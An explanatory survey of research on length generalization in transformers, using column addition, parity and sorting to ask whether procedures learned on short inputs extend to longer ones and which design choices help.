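# Does Procedural Competence Shown on Easy Cases Extend to Harder Unseen Instances?

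## What does it mean for a procedure to extend to harder cases, and how is it tested?

A procedure is a fixed set of steps that solves every instance of a task, whatever its size. In column addition, for example, the steps for adding two three-digit numbers also work for two fifty-digit numbers, with more columns. Language models learn addition from their training data, and they have often added short numbers correctly but made mistakes on long ones. Length generalization means correct performance on instances longer than any in a model's training data or worked examples. The training range is the range of sizes that do appear there.

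Suppose a model gets every three-digit sum right. What follows for fifty digits? It helps to have the procedure written out. Here is 478 + 356, starting from the right:

1. Units: 8 + 6 = 14. Write 4, carry 1.
2. Tens: 7 + 5 + 1 = 13. Write 3, carry 1.
3. Hundreds: 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Write 8, carry 0.
4. No columns remain and the carry is 0, so stop. (A carry of 1 would go in front first.) The answer is 834.

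Column addition repeats one step. The step takes two digits $a$ and $b$ and an incoming carry $c$, writes the last digit of $a + b + c$, and passes on a new carry, which is 1 if the total exceeds 9 and 0 otherwise. It has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs. The carry is the state of the computation, the only thing to remember between columns. This step and a rule for when to stop are enough to add numbers with fifty digits or fifty thousand.

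A perfect score on three-digit sums doesn't show that a model has the procedure, because a table of all one million three-digit sums would earn the same score and be useless at four digits. Training on every one of the 200 cases doesn't guarantee that a model learns the procedure either. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a tiny model on all 10,000 two-digit sums, which cover the 200 cases. The model got 92% of those sums right, but fewer than one in a thousand when Shintani wrote the same sums with a leading zero, as in 049+007. It did no better on real three-digit sums.

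A procedure learned on easy cases can also extend to much harder ones. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes small special-purpose learners that, in several runs, were trained on numbers of at most three digits and then correctly added numbers of 5,000 digits, the largest size tested. So short sums can contain enough information to determine the procedure, but whether a given learner extracts it has to be tested.

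### How a transformer handles a number

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in chunks called tokens. These chunks come from a fixed vocabulary and need not match the columns of a sum. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits at the end, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. If the other number in the sum has a different length, its groups can fall on different columns. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

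The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes how much weight each position should give to each of the tokens so far, then blends in information from those with large weights. In column addition, the weight should fall on the two digits of the current column and on whatever reveals the carry. Attention by itself carries little information about order, which is all that distinguishes 52 from 25, so a transformer uses positional encoding to represent where each token stands in its input. Longer numbers can still cause trouble, because training on short numbers may require the model to find a matching digit four places back but never fifty.

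After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This makes addition awkward in two ways.

The first difficulty is that the model writes the leading digit first, while carries travel from the other end. In 381 + 619 = 1000, an example from Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, the opening 1 depends on the units column, but the model has to produce it before writing any other digit. Writing the answer from the units digit upward removes this difficulty, because the model can recover the carry from the column it has just finished. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) illustrates this with a column whose two digits sum to nine. If the answer digit is 0, a carry came in and goes on to the next column; if it is 9, there was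 no carry.

The second is that the stack of layers has a fixed height, so the model can do only so many operations in sequence before it must produce a token, however long the number is. A chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, gets around this limit because each written step becomes input for the next. Older papers call a fixed format for such steps a scratchpad. Zhou and colleagues describe the effect as unrolling a loop, in which one prediction that needs $n$ steps in sequence becomes $n$ predictions that need one step each.

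The gain from step-by-step reasoning can be modest. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on two-, four- and six-digit sums, asking either for the answer alone or for step-by-step reasoning first. Only the final stage did significantly better with reasoning, by 6.2 percentage points on the problems where both kinds of response finished. On six-digit sums, that version often failed to end its response, which is as much a procedural error as a wrong digit because the procedure includes a stopping rule as well as a repeated step.

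### Three ways to demonstrate a procedure

A developer can train a model on labelled examples, which pair a problem with its correct answer. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers match, without anyone stating the rule. If the model then fails on longer cases, it may have learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers throughout the training range but is not the procedure. Or it may have learned the right procedure and made an error in carrying it out. A score on final answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

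A user can instead put a few worked examples in the prompt. The model then has to continue the pattern without any change to its weights. If it fails, the reason may be that the examples didn't fully specify the method. For instance, three worked sums without a carry don't show how to carry. Success is also ambiguous, because the model may be using addition it learned in training rather than the examples.

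The third way is to write the procedure out as instructions. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested 15 models this way, with every arithmetic step spelled out in the prompt. They argue that failure in this setting suggests a problem with execution, since the prompt gives the model the rule. I find that mostly convincing, but a model can have the instructions and still use another method.

 

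In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) report what looks like a case of this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had accuracy that varied erratically with length when they asked it for ordinary sums, but followed a smooth curve when they prescribed an exact digit-by-digit method and avoided the word "addition". They suggest that the model had been using different methods at different lengths. This explanation fits the results, although they inferred it from accuracy alone.

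### The design of a test

The standard design is to train a model on instances up to some size $N$, or show it demonstrations up to that size, and then test it on larger ones. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for instance, models train on binary sums shorter than 20 digits and are tested on sums of 20 to 60 digits. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right and the model stops in the right place.

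Most such experiments use algorithmic tasks like addition, list reversal or counting, because the experimenter can set the exact size, compute the right answer, and generate unlimited new cases. Nobody needs a language model for long sums, but experimenters withhold tools such as code execution to see how well the model itself carries a procedure through. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro held up far better than the other models once it could run short Python scripts.

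Larger problems do not necessarily make a test more demanding. In addition, a column passes along an incoming carry only when its two digits sum to nine. This happens for one random pair in ten, so three such columns in a row occur at any given place once in a thousand. A rule that works out each carry from only the three columns to the right would therefore get at least 95 of every 100 random fifty-digit sums right, even though it is not the full addition procedure. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also tested sums with the longest possible chain of carries. In one of their set-ups, models that wrote the leading digit first extended well to longer random sums but not at all to sums with these long chains.

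Outsiders also don't know the training range of commercial models. Bie and colleagues gave GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and several other models 100 random sums to solve at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy without tools fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. The results show where each model becomes unreliable, but this isn't strictly a test of length generalization, since the training data may well include fifty-digit sums. Even for Olmo, whose training data are public, Dalton could not rule out that the four- and six-digit test sums appeared early in training, though Dalton reported little exact overlap with the later stages.

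Such boundaries also go out of date quickly. In the June 2026 update of an informal check, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, up to nine digits by nine. No model had solved the nine-digit case in May 2025, but that run scored it against an incorrectly rounded answer, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### What to measure

Final-answer accuracy is the share of instances with a correct answer at the end. It is easy to compute, but it can overstate or understate procedural competence. The three columns of numbers below show runs of a short procedure from Panda and colleagues, with inputs $S_1 = 8$ and $S_2 = 7$. The first run is correct, and the other two contain one error each.

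| Step | Correct run | Slip in the first step | Slip in the fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_3 = S_1 + S_2$ | 15 | **16** | 15 |
| $S_4 = S_3 - S_2$ | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| $S_5 = S_4 - S_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $S_6 = S_4 - S_2$ | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| $S_7 = S_2 + S_5$ (the answer) | 8 | 9 | 8 |

An early error makes the answer wrong in the middle run, even though the model does all the later arithmetic correctly with the numbers it has. The answer in the last run is right because no step after the fourth uses $S_6$.

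*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) defines two further measures that separate these cases. Step accuracy is the share of steps that are correct given the state the model had reached, even if that state was wrong. Both faulty runs score four out of five. Task accuracy is the share of instances completed without any error, so both faulty runs count as failures. If slips were independent, a step accuracy of 99% would give a task accuracy of about 60% at 50 steps and just under 50% at 69 steps. The horizon length is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, usually 50%.

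The gap between answers and steps also appears outside the toy example. In seven of the ten models that usually showed their work, Panda and colleagues found that 12–20% of all examples combined a correct answer with an incorrect step. Some of those steps were probably loose rounding, since the check allowed a deviation of only 0.1%. Still, a correct answer is weak evidence of faithful execution, which means carrying out every step as the procedure prescribes. Checking the steps is also limited, because it covers only what a model writes down. One of the largest models in the study, gpt-oss-120b, showed intermediate values in just 15.5% of its outputs.

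Partial credit can also overstate a model's ability. After Shintani added the zero-padded layout to the training data, the tiny model predicted 85% of characters correctly when given the correct text up to each one, but it got only 44% of the whole sums right.

### What makes a case harder

"Harder" covers several different changes, and a model may cope with one and not another.

The simplest way to make a case harder is to require more repetitions of the same step. Counting is a nearly pure example, because each additional item only requires adding one again. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked more than a hundred model variants how many times a symbol occurs in a list. The models counted exactly up to some length, then switched to round numbers such as 500, which were often far from the correct count.

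A longer case may also require the model to track more state. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a task from quantum physics in which a model multiplies two strings of symbols position by position. Each position can also contribute a factor, such as −1, to a single running product. Gemini 2.5 Pro got half of the problems entirely right at a length of about 80. When the experimenters scored only the symbols, it got half right at a length of 94.

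A case can also be harder because its steps depend on results from much earlier rather than the one just before. Panda and colleagues varied this distance separately from length. In the ten models that showed their steps, accuracy fell from 32% when each step could use only the latest result to 22% when it could use one up to seven results back. Long carry chains create a similar dependence when a model writes the leading digit first.

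Familiar steps can also occur in a new combination. For example, a model may have seen columns that create a carry and columns that pass one on, but never four of the second kind in a row, as in 99999 + 00001. In the same study, average accuracy was about 22% lower on procedures that switched among addition, subtraction, multiplication and division than on procedures that used a single operation.

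Finally, a harder problem may need an idea that the procedure does not contain. For example, adding longer and longer pairs of odd numbers will never prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, which takes a general argument. Tests of length generalization provide little evidence about such problems. Because these problems can't be ranked by digit count, people have to judge which ones are harder, and their judgment may not match what is difficult for a model.

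## Do models trained on short problems learn the procedure or a shortcut?

Many rules give the same answer to every short sum but different answers to long ones, so a perfect score on short sums can't show which rule a model has learned.

An adder using a two-column version of the three-column rule mentioned earlier would work out each carry from only the two columns to the right, assuming that no carry enters those columns from further away. It would get every two-digit sum right, because those sums have no third column for a carry to come from. In longer sums, it would go wrong whenever one column produces a carry and the next two columns to the left both sum to nine, because it would drop the carry that should pass through both.

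With random digits, the failure rate is easy to work out. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to ten or more and 10 sum to exactly nine. A three-digit sum has room for the bad pattern in only one place, so the adder fails with probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045, or on 0.45% of sums. In a fifty-digit sum the pattern can start in any of 48 columns. If these were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be

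$$1 - (1 - 0.0045)^{48} \approx 0.195.$$

They aren't quite independent, because two patterns can't overlap, but an exact calculation gives almost the same figure, 19.6%. So the adder gets roughly one random fifty-digit sum in five wrong. It also fails on every sum of the form 99…9 + 1 with three or more nines. For 9999 + 1, it gives 9000.

Random test sets often miss this. The adder has a 64% chance of a perfect score on 100 random three-digit sums, though 999 + 1 alone would expose it. Extending the training range doesn't remove the problem, because for any range there is an adder of this kind that fits it perfectly. For example, an adder that looks back fifteen columns is perfect up to fifteen digits and fails on about one random sixteen-digit sum in two quadrillion.

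Holding back a random part of the training data is also a poor test of whether a model learned the procedure. Shintani built a lookup table from the single-column cases that occur in a random 80% of all two-digit sums, and the table solved all of the remaining 20%. When the held-out sums were instead ones with sustained carries, the same kind of table solved none of them.

This argument shows only that the data don't determine which rule a model learns. Training could still favour the full procedure, for instance because it is easier for a network to represent than the alternatives. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

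### Early experiments

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, tested whether writing out the steps helps. They took language models already trained on general text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on 100,000 sums with one to eight digits. Some models learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write the columns and carries in a scratchpad first. On sums with nine and ten digits, the answer-only models failed completely, even with a billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a network). The scratchpad models did better as they got larger.

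The scratchpad models had also received more information in training, which could have explained their advantage. To check, the team retrained a scratchpad model to answer directly and found no significant benefit from the earlier scratchpad training. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from writing the steps while solving the problem. However, the test went only two digits past the training range.

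Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) got a more discouraging result in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. One of their tasks was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The procedure is to read from left to right and flip a running answer at each 1. In the other task, the model had to follow a short program that sets variables to true or false, and give the final value.

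Four versions of Google's LaMDA, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on parity strings of 10 to 21 bits. The models were nearly perfect at those lengths and much worse on longer strings, up to the 40 bits tested. Model size made little difference.

A second version of the parity test is more informative because it keeps the length constant. Every string had 30 bits, and the training strings contained between 10 and 20 ones. The model scored 100% in that range and no better than chance outside it. Unfamiliar positions can't explain the failure, since training covered all 30. Anil and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to estimate the total number of ones and convert that total into an answer, without keeping any running state. A model that works this way has to learn separately that 20 is even and 21 is odd, so nothing it learns about one total carries over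 to the next.

The team also compared combinations of fine-tuning, worked examples in the prompt, and scratchpads:

| Method | Within the training range | On longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near-perfect | Poor |
| Examples in the prompt | Poor | Poor |
| Fine-tuning and examples | Near-perfect | Poor |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Near-perfect | Poor |
| Examples and scratchpad | Partial success | Partial success |
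| All three | Near-perfect | Near-perfect, depending on the task |

Fine-tuning with a scratchpad did poorly here, although it had worked for addition a year earlier. Putting worked scratchpad examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, did better on long problems. Given a few short coin-flip problems as examples, the largest LaMDA model could write out correct solutions to problems with 20 flips. This may be because fine-tuning on a narrow range of lengths rewards any rule that works in that range, while a prompted model continues the pattern in its examples.

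Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on multiplication in *Faith and Fate*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which were all the problems up to a size limit except a fifth held back for validation and testing. The model's accuracy was close to perfect on the sizes it had trained on and fell sharply on larger ones. Training on written-out long multiplication gave the same pattern. Some small models begin to generalize only long after they have fitted their training data, so the team kept training well past that point, at a cost of $50,000 for answers alone and $40,000 for written steps. The extra training made no difference to accuracy on the larger problems.

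Dziri and colleagues' explanation is that the model matches pieces of a problem to pieces it saw in training. Long multiplication breaks into a graph of small steps, where each intermediate result depends on a particular chain of earlier ones. They checked how often the chains needed for each test problem appeared in the training data, and found that chains behind correct answers appeared significantly more often than chains behind wrong ones.

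This evidence is only a correlation. A model that carried out long multiplication but had learned some steps better than others would also do best on the steps it had practised most. The written work gives a stronger reason to doubt that the model follows the procedure. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working with at least one error. Those answers must have come at least partly from somewhere other than the written steps, and the team suggests memorized products from the original training data.

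The scores in that study are out of date. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and the newer models mentioned earlier score much higher. But the range of problem sizes in the newer models' training data is unknown, so their scores don't show whether they learned the procedure or a shortcut.

### One training set, two methods

Anil and colleagues also noticed that models with the same architecture, training data and in-range loss (the error that training reduces) could perform very differently on longer strings. The models differed only in training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The researchers didn't establish what the models had learned differently.

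A study of sorting provides much clearer evidence. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. They kept the order of the training data fixed and changed only the random starting weights. All the models sorted 16 numbers with perfect measured accuracy. The team then disabled the attention operation in the second layer. Some models still sorted perfectly, while others failed on almost every list, so the two groups had learned different methods. Only the models that relied on both layers also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly.

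The one-layer method has trouble with numbers that are close together. It can't sort even a short shuffled run of consecutive integers. Random lists of 16 rarely look like this, but longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps, and a list that uses every available number has none. As with the two-column adder, longer inputs contain more of the cases that the method gets wrong. Unlike with the adder, a tester could have found this fault without going beyond 16 numbers, by choosing the right lists.

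Small changes to the scale of the starting weights were enough to determine whether models learned the two-layer method. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 models learned it. All of them learned it when only the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when only the first layer's was raised to 0.012.

When Gatmiry and colleagues trained models to find the smallest number in a list, the simpler one-layer method extended better than the two-layer method. The two-layer method did badly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which again happens more often in long lists. Whether a method extends therefore depends on which inputs it gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common with length, not on how simple or complex the method is.

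### Two-digit training and three-digit failure

Shintani's tiny model, described earlier, had trained on all 200 single-column cases of addition and still failed on 049+007. Shintani then tried to repair it, adding one kind of training example at a time to find out what was wrong.

The first problem was the layout. Padding 49+07=056 with zeros to get 049+007=0056 lengthens the string from nine characters to twelve, so the digits move to new positions and the last three characters fall in positions the model has never used. Shintani tried positional encodings that build in some of the structure of place value. Two of these raised the share of correct characters from 20% to about 35%, but almost no whole answers were right. Only training on the wider layout helped much. It brought accuracy on the zero-padded sums to 44%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary two-digit sums from 92% to 59%.

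Even then, the model got none of the real three-digit sums right when no carry entered the hundreds column. This is because both numbers in the training sums are below 100, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if a carry arrives and 0 if it doesn't. A model can get this digit right by copying the carry or by adding the hundreds digits and the carry. The two rules give the same answer on two-digit sums, but for 241 + 320, the first gives a hundreds digit of 0 and the second gives 5. Shintani compared the model's scores for the two candidate digits and found a strong preference for the one that copied the carry.

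Training on examples aimed at the hundreds digit reversed this preference. Training on an equal amount of repeated familiar data did not, so the content of the examples mattered, not just the extra training. On three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, the model got the first two digits of the answer right 69% of the time, up from 0.02%. But it got only 3% of the whole answers right, because it usually attached the wrong lower digits.

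Shintani tested several remedies for this fault. Extra practice on the upper digits did almost nothing, extra practice on the lower digits helped somewhat, and examples that paired the lower digits with the correct upper ones helped most. In a larger version of the model, when the upper digits were correct, nearly all the remaining errors were in the tens digit. That digit was usually too low when no carry passed into the hundreds and too high when one did. A final set of examples targeted this error.

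| Fault | Examples added to the training data | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in unfamiliar positions | Two-digit sums with leading zeros | Under 0.1% → 44% |
| Hundreds digit copies the carry | Sums aimed at the hundreds digit | 0% → 3% |
| Wrong lower digits after correct upper ones | Lower digits paired with correct upper digits | 31% → 54% |
| Tens digit too low or too high | Sums aimed at the tens digit | 66% → 82% |

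These percentages don't form a single series because the test sets differ, the last row comes from the larger model, and the last two rows compare the targeted examples with an equal amount of other data.

The model failed on 049 + 007 even though it had trained on the same sum in another layout, which shows that a model can fail on a longer string because of position alone. The failure on 241 + 320 had a different cause, since it persisted after the model had seen every position. The model had learned a rule about the hundreds digit that was correct for all its training sums but wrong in general.

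How far this carries over to larger models is uncertain. The smallest model had one layer and never fully mastered even two-digit sums. After the first repair, Shintani also supplied examples chosen to teach what the model lacked, so the later stages are better evidence about how a model learns three-digit addition than about what two-digit training makes possible. Shintani based the account of the copied carry on the model's outputs, scores and attention patterns, and didn't trace it through the weights.

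### What models compute when they add

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) examined the internal workings of a one-layer model for five-digit sums and found something very close to the two-column adder. For each middle digit of the answer, the model uses three attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel. One reads the current column. Another detects whether the next column to the right produces a carry or sums to nine. The third detects whether the column after that produces a carry, and columns further to the right don't affect the digit.

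The model's errors fit this account. It handles 45 + 55, where the carry crosses one column that sums to nine, but is unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry crosses two. It makes these errors on problems of the same length as those it trained on. Long carries are so rare in random sums that the model could reach a low average error without handling them.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, report 99% accuracy for that one-layer model. This is close to the 98.65% of random five-digit sums that the two-column rule would get right. For their own models, they used more layers and added many long carries to the training data. Of 46 models for addition, subtraction or both, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million problems.

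The accurate addition models sort each column into one of three classes: it produces a carry, it doesn't, or it sums to nine, so whether it carries depends on the columns to its right. Later operations resolve the uncertain cases. To test this, the researchers changed only the internal signal for the carry that decided a digit, and exactly that digit of the answer changed. In one five-digit model, they disabled all but 48 of 152 internal components, and the model retained 94% of its accuracy. It retained none when the 48 were chosen at random.

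This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn to carry exactly. But Quirke and colleagues trained these models for particular lengths, between 5 and 15 digits, and the components they found are tied to specific digit positions. A model like this could carry correctly in every sum of its own length and still fail on a sum one digit longer. Its method would count as a shortcut under the definition used here, although it is much closer to column addition than to a lookup table. A model that fails on longer sums may therefore still have a method for carrying.

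The evidence for general language models is less complete. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that three models with seven to eight billion parameters use only the next column to predict a carry. They trained simple classifiers to read the answer's digits from the internal states of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B as these models produced the first digit. The classifiers recovered the middle digit with some success, but got the last digit right less than 24% of the time.

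The errors support the same conclusion. Both models almost always got the first digit right, except when the next column summed to nine, which made the first digit depend on columns further right. Their accuracy then fell to between 71% and 86%. Llama-3-8B writes three digits as a single token and had no trouble with three-digit sums. On six-digit sums, its accuracy dropped sharply when a carry came from beyond the next column.

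The models probably do more than look one column ahead, though. A model that did only this would have to guess when the next column summed to nine, and would be right half the time. Mistral and Gemma did clearly better, so they must have had some information about the column after that. The one-column rule should also get the first digit right only about 95% of the time, because nine is the most common sum and occurs in one in ten random columns. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4%, close to what they measured, because they treat all nineteen possible column sums as equally likely.

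Kruthoff's *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (2024) reports that small models have separate components for adding digits and for carrying. It also reports suggestive evidence of the same arrangement in three language models similar in size to Baeumel's. This is compatible with Baeumel's finding, since a model can have components for carrying that work only over a short distance. Quirke and colleagues also cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model combined lookup tables with an estimate of the answer's size.

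### When failure has another cause

A model may fail on long inputs because it never learned the procedure, because it has no experience with distant positions, or because it learned to stop writing after a certain length. Anil and colleagues tested the last two explanations on their fine-tuned scratchpad models for parity. They padded the short training strings with blank symbols so that every problem had the same number of tokens and the relevant bit was always at a familiar distance. This helped, but the models still did poorly on longer strings.

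The errors on those strings began early. A model could get the first ten steps right on a short string but make mistakes in the same ten steps on a longer one. The longer input somehow interfered with steps the model could otherwise do. An accumulation of mistakes can't explain this, because the number of steps completed is the same.

To find out how, the researchers trained more models with every symbol blanked out except the current bit and the latest running answer. These models extended perfectly to longer strings. So the models could learn a single step that works at any length, but they had difficulty finding the right bit among many others. Whether such a model has learned the procedure depends on whether finding the right bit counts as part of it. Similarly, a person who can add any column but keeps losing their place can't reliably add long numbers, and teaching them to carry wouldn't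 fix that.

Models may also fail on longer problems because slips accumulate. In the step-by-step solutions that Dziri and colleagues examined, correct operations on values that were already wrong usually outnumbered new errors, so much of the incorrect working came from earlier mistakes.

The error rate per step can help separate these cases. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a LaMDA model with worked examples in each prompt and found that this rate stayed roughly constant throughout the solution, as one would expect from a model that repeats the right step and occasionally makes a mistake. In models fine-tuned with a scratchpad but no worked examples, the error rate rose abruptly once the input was longer than any in training, which suggests that the method had stopped working.

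## Which design choices let a trained procedure extend, and how far?

The parity models that Anil and colleagues trained could learn the repeated step but had trouble finding its inputs in a long string. Many later fixes make those inputs easier to find by changing the problem's format or the position labels. Others let a network repeat its computation more times on longer problems.

### Reversed digits and index hints

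Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained small transformers on sums of up to 40 digits and tested them on up to 100. Writing every number backwards, so that 42 + 39 = 81 became 24 + 93 = 18, let the models start with the units. They were more accurate with this format than with the normal one under all four positional encodings tested. With the digits in normal order, accuracy fell beyond 60 digits even with the best encoding, probably because of longer chains of carries.

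Reversing the digits doesn't show the model which ones to add together. Zhou and colleagues found that when models with 10-digit training made mistakes on 11-digit sums, the models had often used a digit next to the correct one. Writing each pair of digits side by side only moved the mistake to a neighbouring place in the answer.

Index hints, which put a letter in front of each digit to mark its column, worked better. With them, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. To find the digit that follows b in the answer, the model can look for the earlier b's, however far back they are, and use the digits after them. Without hints, none of the encodings extended beyond the training range, and some did badly even within it.

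A 100-digit sum needs more labels than a 40-digit one, and a label the model had not seen in training would be useless. The labels for each training sum therefore started at a random place in a fixed list of 102, so the model trained on all of them, though never on many more than 40 at once. The list also limits how long a sum can be, since a 110-digit sum would need more labels than the list contains.

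The best of ten models got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. How far the method extended depended heavily on the training range. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not extend to longer sums, but training on up to 20 digits extended to 25, up to 30 extended to 45, and up to 40 extended to 100. A model that fails to extend from very short cases might therefore extend from somewhat longer ones.

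### Positions that line up the columns

Longer problems put digits in new positions and increase the distance between digits that belong together. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, isolated the effect of distance. They kept the text at 256 tokens and varied only the gap between a group of ten tokens and the place where the model had to copy it. Models trained on gaps of 15 to 25 tokens did worse outside that range, even though every position was familiar.

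RoPE, the usual encoding in large language models, did worst in this test, and using no positional encoding did best. A transformer without one can still learn something about order, because each token can attend only to earlier tokens. But the ranking isn't general, since an encoding called FIRE did best in the addition experiments of Zhou and colleagues. FIRE expresses the distance between two tokens as a fraction of the current position, on a logarithmic scale. The fraction never exceeds 1, so a long input doesn't produce values far outside the range seen in training.

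Training on every position used in the test doesn't guarantee that a model will handle longer inputs correctly. In experiments from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), random shifts during training covered all those positions, and accuracy on longer inputs improved but stayed imperfect.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, put the column labels into the positional encoding, which avoids the extra text that index hints need. Their Abacus embeddings number the digits from the start of each number instead of the start of the text. Here is 478 + 356 = 834 with its digits reversed:

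| Token | 8 | 7 | 4 | + | 6 | 5 | 3 | = | 4 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Abacus label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Abacus label, random start at 57 | 57 | 58 | 59 | 0 | 57 | 58 | 59 | 0 | 57 | 58 | 59 |

In the ordinary numbering, the tens digits 7, 5 and 3 are at positions 2, 6 and 10, and the gaps between them grow as the numbers get longer. With Abacus labels, all three are labeled 2. During training, the labels start from a random value between 1 and 100, as in the last row, so that short sums give the model practice with high labels. In the test, they start from 1.

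Models trained for one day on a single graphics processor, with sums of up to 20 digits, could add numbers of up to 120 digits. That is about where the labels used in training end. The highest starting label is 100 and a 20-digit sum can have a 21-digit answer, so training never goes beyond label 120. The longer sums therefore use only labels that appeared in training.

Abacus labels, which line up digits, can help a model handle longer numbers without helping it handle more of them. McLeish and colleagues also trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to as many as 30 digits, models with Abacus labels sorted 69% of lists correctly, against 55% with FIRE. When the lists instead grew to as many as 30 numbers, the Abacus models sorted only 10% correctly, against 21% with FIRE.

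### Longer numbers and more of them

Cho, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, tried to extend addition to longer numbers and to more numbers per problem. They combined the same kind of shared label, which they call position coupling, with a scratchpad of running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96, the model starts from zero and writes 57, 105 and 201. One label gives a digit's column. Another matches each number in the problem with a running total, so the model can find the number to add next.

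The running totals keep each step small because the model reads only two digits at a time, however long the list. A model that writes the answer directly has to read a digit from every number to produce one digit of the sum. This difference appeared in the attention of trained models. On sums of eleven numbers, a model without a scratchpad attended to eleven places at once, while a model with running totals and coupled positions mostly attended to two.

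A small two-layer model trained on up to ten numbers of up to ten digits reached a median accuracy of at least 90% at every size up to thirty numbers of 30 digits. The largest of these problems requires 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy corresponds to roughly one wrong token in 10,000 if errors are independent. Both coupled positions and a scratchpad were necessary. Models with coupled positions but no scratchpad scored close to zero outside the training range, and models with a scratchpad that used FIRE or no positional encoding instead of coupled positions failed completely on thirteen 13-digit numbers.

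Multiplication required a third set of labels and a scratchpad with two stages, one for multiplying by each digit and one for adding up the results. Models trained on factors of up to ten digits reached a median accuracy of at least 78% on multiplications of up to 20 by 15 digits. The method extended both tasks two- to threefold. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it applies only where someone knows the task's structure well enough to design the labels.

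### Traces that imitate a Turing machine

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, looked for a scratchpad format that could serve any algorithm. They took the idea from the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and changes one cell of a tape at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Such a machine can run any algorithm, and its tape barely changes from one step to the next. A model can therefore write out the whole computation by copying the previous line with a small edit. In the team's notation, 478 + 356 would look roughly like this:

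| Line | What has changed |
|---|---|
| 478+356 | |
| 47i+35g (1,4) | 8 + 6 = 14: carry 1, answer so far 4 |
| 4h+3f (1,34) | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13: carry 1, answer so far 34 |
| e+d (0,834) | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8: carry 0, answer so far 834 |
| 834 | |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the current column. The team paired this format with a positional encoding that earlier work had found good for copying. Some attention heads see only the last few tokens, while others see the whole text without position information.

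After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy and multiplied them by one- or three-digit numbers with 97%. It also learned to solve a simple regression problem by gradient descent, the step-by-step fitting method behind most machine learning. It extended this procedure from 50 data points to 80 with 95% accuracy, allowing for small rounding differences.

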